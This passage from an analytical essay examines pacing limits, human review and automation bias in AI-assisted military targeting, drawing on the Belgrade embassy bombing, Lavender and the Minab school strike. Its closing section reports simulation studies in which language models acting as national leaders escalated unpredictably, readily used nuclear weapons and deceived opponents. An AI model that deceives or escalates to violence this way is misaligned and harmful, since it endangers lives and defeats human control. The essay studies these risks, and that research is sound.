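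The convention works by consensus, so any member can block the next text as well. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the main developers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out. It could still affect coalition operations. An ally bound by the ICRC's limits might refuse to let autonomous drones with looser limits fly from its airfields, as some NATO members restricted the use of their bases in 1999.

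## Limiting the pace of strikes

A minister can limit an autonomous weapon to 12 attacks per mission, but commanders can order many missions in a day. A tempo limit slows or caps strikes across a whole campaign so that people can review them. Its supporters worry that human approval means little if targets arrive too fast. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

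No armed force appears to have announced a tempo limit of this kind. Israel's ceiling of 500 endangered civilians a day in October 2023 came fairly close, but it counted people rather than strikes and lasted two days. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard, according to The Cove. The Cove describes a commander with ninety seconds to act on a target recommended by software. American policy favours speed. The Nation (2026) describes a January memorandum in which Hegseth told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" institution. Just Security reviewed the military AI bills before Congress in July and found that none dealt with the pace or scale of operations. It also noted that the American military tends to resist limits on either.

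### Four designs

The simplest design is a daily cap on the number of targets that forces may strike. Software could enforce it like a cumulative casualty limit, by holding any request above the cap until a senior officer releases it. Staff first need a firm definition of a target, because a planner close to the cap could otherwise list four buildings as one compound. Somebody also has to divide the cap among units, or the units that file first will use it up.

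A minimum review time is the shortest time allowed between a recommendation and the attack. ARI, a Washington policy group, proposes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that Congress require at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need if they notified Congress, and systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the number largely on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers could form almost no picture of the road in under three seconds, and their understanding kept improving until about seven.

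A driver glancing at a road is only loosely comparable to an officer deciding whether a lorry carries a missile, and ARI presents five seconds only as a minimum. A five-second delay might stop a weapon from firing before anyone could react, but it would hardly slow a campaign. At five seconds each, one officer could approve an average day's targets in the Iran war in less than half an hour. A useful minimum for planned strikes would have to be several minutes. Software can enforce it by locking the approval button until the time has passed, but an officer could still approve the strike without reading the file.

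With a planned halt, leaders authorise a set number of strikes or days and then review the campaign before it continues. They might allow 500 strikes or seven days, whichever comes first. The halt is easiest to enforce if commanders' authority to order offensive strikes expires and returns only when a leader signs a new authorisation. If strikes continue unless a leader objects, a busy or divided government will probably let them continue, much as NATO entered the third phase of its Kosovo air campaign without a formal vote. Air defence would have to continue during any halt.

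Leaders can also order an automatic stop when losses or errors exceed a set limit. Suppose they will tolerate wrong targets in 2 per cent of strikes. Auditors check 50 of each day's strikes, and offensive operations stop if the auditors find four or more with wrong targets. At a true error rate of 2 per cent, chance alone would cause a stop about once every eight weeks. If the error rate rose to 10 per cent, the probability of a stop on the first day would be about 75 per cent.

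Errors are hard to find within a day. A force knows quickly when it has lost an aircraft, but it may take months to learn who was in a building. One of the bills that Just Security reviewed, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, already uses error rates. It would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, provided that the weapon made no more errors than trained people. A government could use the same comparison to decide when a weapon must stop. Another bill, described in The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, would write into law a stop much like the one in the Pentagon's directive. A weapon unable to finish an engagement within its limits would have to break it off until people had reviewed it.

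After a Patriot unit shot down a Tornado in 2003, the U.S. Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require an extra human step. The safeguard failed ten days later, when an officer's order to make launchers ready led to a second shootdown. A study quoted by ARI concluded that the officer either did not know the order would have that effect or forgot it under pressure. Crews restarting after a stop should therefore need one order to lift the stop and a separate order to fire.

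### Working out a cap

Leaders can derive a daily cap from the time that reviewers have. For each kind of reviewer, the calculation is:

reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ minutes per target = targets per day

Suppose a headquarters has nine intelligence analysts and three lawyers to review planned strikes. Each person can spend six hours a day on reviews, and each target needs 20 minutes from one analyst and 20 minutes from one lawyer. The analysts can review 9 × 6 × 60 ÷ 20 = 162 targets a day, but the lawyers can review only 3 × 6 × 60 ÷ 20 = 54. The cap is therefore 54 targets a day, and hiring more analysts would not raise it.

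Cutting each review to ten minutes would double the cap to 108, so whoever sets the review time largely determines the pace of the war. To choose that time, the headquarters could give reviewers old files, some with known mistakes, and measure how long they need to find most of the mistakes.

A commander who wants a higher cap can also ask for more reviewers. At 20 minutes per target, 19 analysts and 19 lawyers could review 342 targets a day, the average in Iran. A large military could probably find 38 people, so a cap based on staff time might not slow even a very fast campaign. But more staff would not give a leader more time to review targets, so a cap meant to protect political review could cover only the targets referred to the leader.

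### When the attacker can wait

The case for slowing down is strongest for planned strikes on fixed targets, because the attacker chooses when to strike. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, an American reserve officer and data scientist, accepts that missile defence requires relaxing some safeguards. But he thinks skipping human judgment is far more dangerous than delay in planned strikes, where the legal questions and the risk of escalation are most serious. He therefore wants to slow particular steps and leave the rest at machine speed.

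Just Security relays reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school at Minab, a fixed building, though as of July the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. If the reports are right, somebody had already noticed the problem, and staff might have needed only a few hours to compare the file with recent pictures. A longer review would not have helped if commanders could still ignore the warning, so the rule would also have to require them to hold the strike until somebody had answered it.

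Extra time does little to solve the "triage trap" in the title of Talbert's article, in which software determines which options a commander sees. If it shows one building and filters out two other plausible ones, a commander with ten more minutes will probably spend them studying that building. Talbert wants military doctrine to require software to show alternatives and uncertainty. He also suggests that one person should find a target and another approve it, and that the approver should state in a sentence why the target qualifies now. He admits that these steps take staff and time, and that people under pressure will find ways around them.

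In an exercise Talbert took part in, an AI system watching a hotel's cameras missed a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered, and it gave that camera's pictures a low priority. After another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. Extra time allowed the analyst to catch the system's mistake, but the analyst also needed a reason to look and access to the low-priority pictures.

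### Circuit breakers

Paul Scharre, who studied the Patriot shootdowns, compares the danger of very fast warfare to a stock-market crash. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, and about a trillion dollars of market value disappeared. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly, but Scharre points out in an article excerpted by CNAS (2018), the think tank where he works, that battlefields have nothing similar.

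Circuit breakers work because an exchange can see every trade and stop all the traders at once. No trader loses an advantage by pausing, since the others must pause too. An army that pauses on its own may lose its advantage to an enemy that keeps fighting. Strikes also can't be undone, whereas an exchange can cancel some bad trades afterwards.

A 2015 article in Defense One argued that a person in the decision process could act as a "human circuit breaker". It cited Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American nuclear missiles was a malfunction and did not report it as an attack. However, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* warns that people in the loop may only delay escalation if nothing stops the other side. It notes that human investors made the 2010 stock market crash worse by selling as prices fell.

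The center proposes a treaty that would build a common circuit breaker into military AI. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and kinds of weapon. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back attacks, while surveillance continued. The center acknowledges that an aggressor might gain by staying below the threshold. For example, a small force could seize an island, and the defender's reinforcements could then trigger the pause. The center would adjust the metric and allow proportionate responses, but it accepts that defenders might still suffer short-term defeats, which a government that is losing territory is unlikely to tolerate.

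It would also be hard to check that everyone had installed the breaker, because an army could show inspectors one version of its software and use another the next day. The center cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent, but that organisation's inspectors can examine physical stores of chemicals.

A slower pace may matter most between countries with nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains why fast conventional fighting could make nuclear war more likely. Leaders who fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision may plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or give commanders advance authority to use them. Time pressure also makes leaders more likely to rely on snap judgments. A pause would give both governments time to work out whether a strike was a mistake, a limited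 attack or the start of something larger.

Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat, and there is too little evidence yet to settle how AI will affect them. Faster detection could give leaders more time, because they would learn of a launch sooner. A sensible tempo limit would therefore slow attacks without slowing sensors and warning systems. In a talk summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz considers two features of autonomous weapons, their speed and the loss of human control. Limiting tempo would address only part of this problem, because a drone that waits an hour before attacking can still pick the wrong target.

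### What slowing down costs

Mobile targets may leave while staff wait for a review or for the next day's allowance. Leaders could exempt dynamic targets from the cap, but these made up nearly a third of all targets in Iran. Hegseth's definition of a dynamic target covers any target a pilot receives after taking off, so a planner could avoid the cap by assigning targets after the aircraft had launched. The exemption would need to depend on whether the target was likely to move.

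A cap on strikes can also deprive the attacker of surprise, because it could spread the first day's attacks over a week. Leaders can avoid this problem by capping reviews instead of strikes. In the month before a war, the headquarters with three lawyers could review 54 targets a day for 30 days, or 1,620 in total. It could then strike 1,000 of them in a day, after the usual last check.

A slower campaign may also kill more people. Suppose a force has 2,000 targets to strike, and enemy missiles kill ten people a day until it finishes. At 100 strikes a day the campaign lasts 20 days, and at 50 it lasts 40, so the missiles kill 200 more people at the slower pace. The slower pace would save lives overall only if it prevented more than 200 deaths across the 2,000 strikes, or more than one for every ten. That seems possible in a crowded city but unlikely in a desert. This calculation also depends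 on the war ending once every target has been struck, which is not guaranteed.

An enemy that knows about a limit can exploit it by repairing radars during a scheduled halt, or by building decoys. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew the attackers' strikes, and the attackers lost about half their forces. Under a daily cap, each strike on a decoy would also use up one of the day's permitted strikes, though longer reviews might expose more decoys.

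The hardest objection is that a rival may not slow down. Chatham House reports Admiral Cooper as saying that AI helped American leaders in the Iran war to decide "faster than the enemy can react", and few commanders would give up that advantage. ARI concedes that even a five-second delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons without one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be much use against China, because the pace and scale would be so different. But the nuclear danger Horowitz describes would also be greatest in a war with China. The reasons for both speed and restraint would therefore be strongest in such a war, and nobody has a good way to weigh losing a battle against a somewhat lower chance of nuclear war.

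### Alone or by agreement

A government can limit the pace of its own strikes when delay would do it little harm. For example, it can set a minimum review time for fixed targets or plan to halt strikes once the enemy can no longer do much damage. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that states can already give commanders enough time and authority to question software, even while treaties remain politically difficult. Chatham House also thinks binding international rules are unlikely soon, but says armed forces have their own interest in adopting rules that reduce mistaken strikes.

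A government that sets a limit unilaterally can keep the details secret so that the enemy cannot plan around them. It can also drop the limit whenever it likes. Secrecy helps if the aim is only to catch mistakes, but a secret limit cannot reassure an opponent who fears a sudden, overwhelming attack.

Limits that would leave one side exposed need agreement, especially when two automated forces face each other. Horowitz proposes a modest first step, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Countries would share information about military systems that rely on machine learning, which would make an accident less likely to lead to escalation but would not slow any strikes. He sees some hope in the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control nuclear weapons, since both countries want to avoid an unintended war.

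If governments ever negotiated a limit on the pace of strikes, a daily cap or a halt at set hours would be easier to check than a minimum review time. A country under attack can count many of the strikes that land on it and can tell when they stop, but it cannot see how long an enemy officer spent reviewing each target.

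## Does a person approving targets at speed exercise judgment?

A minimum review time helps only if the officer spends it judging the target. The case for having leaders approve individual targets assumes that they would sometimes refuse one, while those who would leave targets to commanders assume that officers apply their expertise to each strike. If approval has become a formality, moving it from a colonel to a minister changes who is blamed without making anyone safer. Leaders would then do better to decide on target classes and weapon limits while they have time to think, or to slow the strikes until whoever approves them can judge each target again.

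Approval involves judgment if the approver would have refused a bad target. To do so, the approver needs time, information that could reveal the fault, and the freedom to say no. An unbroken record of approvals, like Donald Rumsfeld's in 2003, is poor evidence for or against judgment. Experiments can provide better evidence because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong.

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

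Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called algorithm aversion by psychologists and can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

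In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and published the results as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had five untimed practice rounds, then ten test rounds with a limit of either ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

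People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew most were better at judging when to trust it. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. Participants were also more likely to change their answer when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The rows on AI advice cover only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

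| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a right AI answer, out of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

For targeting, the most useful figure is how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. Cadets did so about one time in 12, and the public more than one time in six. These rates leave out participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change.

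The cadets' advantage may not all come from their training. The public did little better than chance during practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the researchers adjust for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. But the two groups took the test three years apart, the cadets all served in one country's army, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

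The figures for algorithm aversion, in which both groups seem to have rejected good advice nearly half the time, are probably too high. The researchers count people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the 516 cadet rounds in the analysis are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent is 519). If the analysis covers all of those rounds, cadets who had the right answer from the start and saw the AI agree with them are counted as rejecting its advice.

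The experiment differs from a targeting cell in ways that mostly make it easier to resist bad advice. Participants gave an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an officer using Maven usually sees the recommendation first. The advice was wrong about half the time, which would keep most people alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row is therefore more likely to accept a bad one. The exercise took a median of 12 minutes, so participants were not tired from a long shift, and no lives were at stake.

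It also provides little evidence of how much time matters. Every test round was short, and the harder rounds also concealed more of the aircraft, so the results cannot show what difference an extra five minutes would have made. Nobody has run the test on presidents or defence ministers.

Still, most cadets rejected bad advice within seconds when the evidence was in front of them, so a fast decision can involve judgment. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be hidden, and the researchers excluded those rounds when they measured automation bias because participants could not check the advice. An officer who approves a strike on a building from its file often cannot check the advice either, because the roof may be clearly visible but the officer cannot see who uses the building now.

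### Twenty seconds in Gaza

An army's own rules can also make approval a formality, even if its officers have no bias towards machines. The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. They said that after a check of several hundred names found the program about 90 per cent accurate, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and that he added nothing but a stamp of approval.

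If 10 per cent of 37,000 identifications were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. Checking the target's sex would catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not cases where the program had mistaken a male teacher or police officer for a fighter.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli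 commanders were willing to accept.

Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the army had an interest in denying what they said. But the Post's version does not rule out quick approvals. If commanders had decided that a 90 per cent chance was good enough, a junior officer who spent 20 seconds on a name could have been doing what the policy required. An officer who spent an hour and still thought a man was only probably a militant would have had to approve him as a target too. The important judgment was the commanders' choice of how much certainty to require, combined with a casualty threshold that let officers risk many bystanders' lives for a junior fighter.

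### The wrong address in Belgrade

The bombing of the Chinese embassy on 7 May 1999 shows that a slow review may achieve little. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress that July. The CIA, which did not normally propose targets, had nominated the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. A CIA officer had the street address but no map that marked the building, so he estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets, using a technique that soldiers learn for finding distant points in open country. He identified the wrong building, a few hundred metres from the right one.

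The wrong building was the Chinese embassy. China had moved its embassy there in 1996, but the databases that NATO and American staff used to check for protected sites still had the old address. Reviewers therefore found no protected site at the target.

The CIA was working on the file by mid-April, so there were about three weeks in which to catch the mistake. During that time, reviewers could consider whether a military supply headquarters was lawful and useful to bomb, and how many people a strike might hurt, but the building they were assessing was not at the coordinates in the file. On the night of the attack, a B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs, which killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised, but China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

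An intelligence officer came close to preventing the strike. When he saw the nomination, he suspected that the supply headquarters was in a different building nearby, though he did not know that the target was an embassy. In the days before the strike he telephoned his doubts to the staff in Naples who were running the American side of the campaign, but they did not stop the mission. Diplomats who had visited the building were the most likely to recognise it, and Tenet said that nobody who might have known was consulted.

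President Clinton would have immediately refused a target labelled "Chinese embassy". Few strikes in the war were as politically damaging, and leaders were well placed to understand why, but the target file described the building as a supply office. A factual mistake can therefore prevent sound political judgment as well as sound military judgment.

### A school on a validated list

The mistake at Minab, in southern Iran, lasted much longer. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The fullest summary of Bloomberg's investigation of the strike is Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, from a partisan newsletter, though the headline overstates the evidence. By 2017, commercial satellite images seem to have shown new walls between the school and the base, and separate entrances.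 A 2018 image showed bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, explains that this had no effect because the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop its targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

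Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, Democratic senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each review may have made the next one less careful, since a target that has passed five checks looks safer to approve than one that has passed only one, even if all five relied on the same old entry.

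The U.S. military had further chances to catch the mistake in 2026. The Pentagon's software for developing targets had alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed those alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*). American doctrine also includes an optional check, target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether U.S. Central Command carried out the vetting.

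Human reviewers would normally have checked the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that a reviewer who saw something odd could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures. But a reviewer who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to ask for one.

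Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked anyway. Lawfare reports that the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work after 2022. Under Hegseth that number fell below 20, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to Erfan. None of these specialists assessed the Minab site before the attack.

On the morning of Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran, at least two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. Airwars counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission gives the same total and says 123 were children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, and RUSI's "nearly 200" is also above most later counts.

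### What the software did, and what the Pentagon has published

Early accounts of the Minab strike mostly cleared AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. Bloomberg's later reporting, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), draws on people involved in the internal review and gives software a larger part. Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. It did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, believes that a person made the final decision, but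 this is his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

These accounts fit together fairly well. People put the false information into the database and left it there, and Maven passed it on. Some staff apparently expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so in this case. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The West Point experiment could not test for it, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. If CNN's sources are also right, commanders dismissed alarms that a different program raised.

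Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After Minab, though, it added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Adding the feature is not necessarily an admission of fault, but it suggests that the software could have done more to catch the mistake.

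Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. But Maven had saved staff hours of work on target lists, and Washington had a month to prepare the attack, so staff could have used those hours to check the old entries.

The Pentagon has still not published its findings. The first two stages of its damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, leaders had not ordered the usual next stage, in which intelligence analysts review all the evidence, Cohen reports. An American official said that a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage. The general submitted findings to Central Command in April, and the official attributed the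 delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years. Cohen's sources say that only a handful of officers are allowed to see what the inquiry learned from its interviews. Commanders still bombing Iran therefore could not use that information to avoid another such mistake.

In October senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). More than three weeks after the 3 November elections, the Pentagon had still released nothing, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). President Trump had said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. By contrast, Tenet publicly explained the embassy bombing within 11 weeks.

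Until the report comes out, most of what the public knows about AI's part in the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials. Some may be protecting the commanders and others the software. No one has published how long the person who approved the strike looked at the file.

### Same file, same mistake

In both Belgrade and Minab, the error entered the file well before anyone gave final approval. In Belgrade, the file gave the wrong location for the supply headquarters for about three weeks. In Minab, the target database gave the wrong description of the school for at least seven years. Somebody with relevant knowledge had doubts in both cases, but the doubts never reached anyone willing and able to stop the strike. The CIA officer did reach the right headquarters by telephone, but the analyst's 2019 note never got that far.

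Haste mattered much more at Minab than in Belgrade. A rule that held back every target with an unanswered warning might have saved the school at Minab. The same rule would have let the Belgrade strike go ahead, because the databases contained no warning. To stop it, somebody would have had to look for evidence outside the file, by asking a diplomat or consulting a current city guide.

Software could do some of that checking. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a program might well have found both the school and the embassy. It would also raise false alarms, and officers who see hundreds of them may start to bypass the warnings, as commanders did with the alerts about old intelligence.

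Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the American military, told O'Connor that in his experience these casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without such checks, an army cannot tell how often its approvers catch mistakes or whether they are improving.

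### Half of 130

Even a hurried, unreliable review can be worth keeping. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets in Iran were wrong, since nobody has published the real rate. A review that caught half of those 130 wrong targets would leave 65. That is a poor result if each one could be a school, but abolishing the review would double the number.

Approvers also reject legitimate targets by mistake. If they did this with 2 per cent of the other 12,870 targets, they would delay about 257 legitimate strikes to prevent 65 mistaken ones. Most commanders would probably accept that trade-off for warehouses, but not for missile launchers that are about to fire.

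A second reviewer who caught half of the remaining 65 mistakes would leave about 33, but two people who read the same file tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 100 of the 130 errors come from false entries in a database and 30 from misread pictures. Reviewers at a screen might catch 24 of the misread pictures and none of the false entries, which would leave 106 wrong targets. With twice as much time, they might catch the last six misread pictures. To catch the other 100 errors, staff would have to correct the database or compare it with another source.

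A president would catch very few errors of fact, because the files on wrong targets would look much like the rest. A president who reviewed ten targets a day would see 380 over the 38-day campaign, and at an error rate of 1 per cent about four would be wrong. If Hegseth had read the Minab entry, he would have seen the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard base and almost certainly approved it.

Leaders are much better placed to catch unwise targets, because one sentence in an accurate file may be enough to show the problem. A president can see quickly that a strike would kill the person with whom an envoy is negotiating, or destroy a famous bridge a week before talks. The same 380 reviews could do a lot of good here if officers selected targets for review by political importance. The decision might take less than a minute and still be a real one, because the president would draw on weeks of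 thought about the war.

Preventing some bad strikes takes both factual knowledge and political judgment. If the file on the Minab base had shown a girls' school next door, a minister could have asked why the missiles had to arrive on a Saturday morning. Analysts had to establish that the school existed, but political leaders can reasonably claim the decision about whether hitting the base at that hour justified the risk to the children.

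Leaders can also reduce factual errors without checking each target. They decide how many people check for civilian harm, whether commanders may bypass a warning, and whether to fund connecting analysts' notes to the target database. In January 2026 a defence secretary could have asked how many of the first day's targets relied on pictures more than a year old. An accurate answer would have included the school in Minab, because the pictures used for it were seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites.

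## Can political judgment be set down in advance, and authority taken back?

Suppose a defence minister signs the 14-day rule for bridges on a Monday, allowing commanders to strike bridges on the enemy's supply routes that carry military traffic. On Tuesday the enemy's government says through a neighbouring country that it is ready to talk. Its delegates must cross one of those bridges to reach the border. The enemy's army is still using the bridge, so a colonel who orders a strike on it that night follows the rule exactly. On Wednesday the minister learns that the talks are off.

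A written rule works well when the things it mentions change. If the army stops using a bridge, the traffic condition is no longer met and the colonel can no longer strike it. The rule can also cover a political change, but only one that somebody foresaw. For example, the minister could have it halt strikes within 20 kilometres of the border once talks begin. Even then, somebody has to tell the colonel that talks have begun, and at first perhaps only three people in the foreign ministry know.

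The longer a rule lasts, the more likely it is to go out of date. If there is a 3 per cent chance each day that events will make the minister want a different rule, the chance of this happening within 14 days is 1 − 0.97¹⁴, or about 35 per cent. Within three days it is about 9 per cent. Nobody knows the real daily figure, and it must be much higher during negotiations than in a stalemate. A minister might therefore sign a two-week rule in a quiet month and a two-day rule while envoys are travelling.

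### What machines predict and what people want

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which helps separate what software can take over from what leaders must still decide. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the lorry on the screen carries missile parts. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether stopping that lorry is worth risking the talks. AI makes prediction cheaper, and when something gets cheaper, the things people use alongside it usually become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expected AI to make human judgment more important in war.

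They think automation works best where the data are good and people agree on what they want, as when a ship shoots down a missile heading towards it. If the aim is clear but the data are poor, armies may automate too early. If the data are good but the aim is hard to specify, people should use the machine's predictions but make the decision themselves. In the bridge example, the drone video is as good on Tuesday as it was on Monday, but the government no longer knows whether it wants the bridge down, so the decision has moved from the first case to the third.

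Goldfarb and Lindsay, writing before ChatGPT, distinguished the predictions machines make from the reasoning about what matters, which they left to people. Language models have since blurred that distinction by supplying some of the reasoning. An officer can give a model a war aim and a list of bridges and get back a ranking with reasons, some of them diplomatic.

Their economic argument has held up better. Easier prediction has given the minister more judgments to make. The minister's staff could ask a model for 200 ways the politics might change over the next two weeks, and the list would probably include some that no adviser had thought of. But someone then has to decide what the forces should do in each case, which takes ten hours at three minutes each.

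The staff could try to save those ten hours by having a model predict the minister's answers from past decisions. The model might do well on ordinary bridges and still be useless because it fails to predict refusals. If the minister would refuse 1 per cent of strikes, a program that approves everything agrees with the minister 99 per cent of the time and misses every refusal. Refusals are also the hardest answers to learn, because there are few of them and each may depend on circumstances that have never arisen.

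A defender of such software could point out that ministers have always relied on aides who know their minds. If a minister tells the armed forces to treat the model's answers as the minister's own, voters can hold the minister responsible for that choice, as they could for choosing a bad aide. This is a fair reply, but it makes the model's approval another kind of advance approval, with the same weakness on Tuesday, whereas an aide who hears about the talks can ask the minister.

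It would be safer to let the model hold strikes but not approve them. A program with access to diplomatic messages could detect that talks had begun, find the bridges on the delegates' route, and freeze strikes on them until the minister decided. Holding a bridge strike by mistake usually delays it by a few hours, while a mistaken strike may end the talks. This would work badly for missile launchers, which can fire or drive away during the hold.

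### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the political decisions themselves. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model run eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. Some runs began in peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models this way. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

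Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the simulations ran to more than 300 turns, and the models reasoned about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them.

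More capable models were not more cautious. All three readily used nuclear weapons, though all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides believed each other's threats, the conflict sped up, which is the opposite of what deterrence is supposed to achieve. Under acute pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but Payne reports that none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Human leaders have sometimes done so, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

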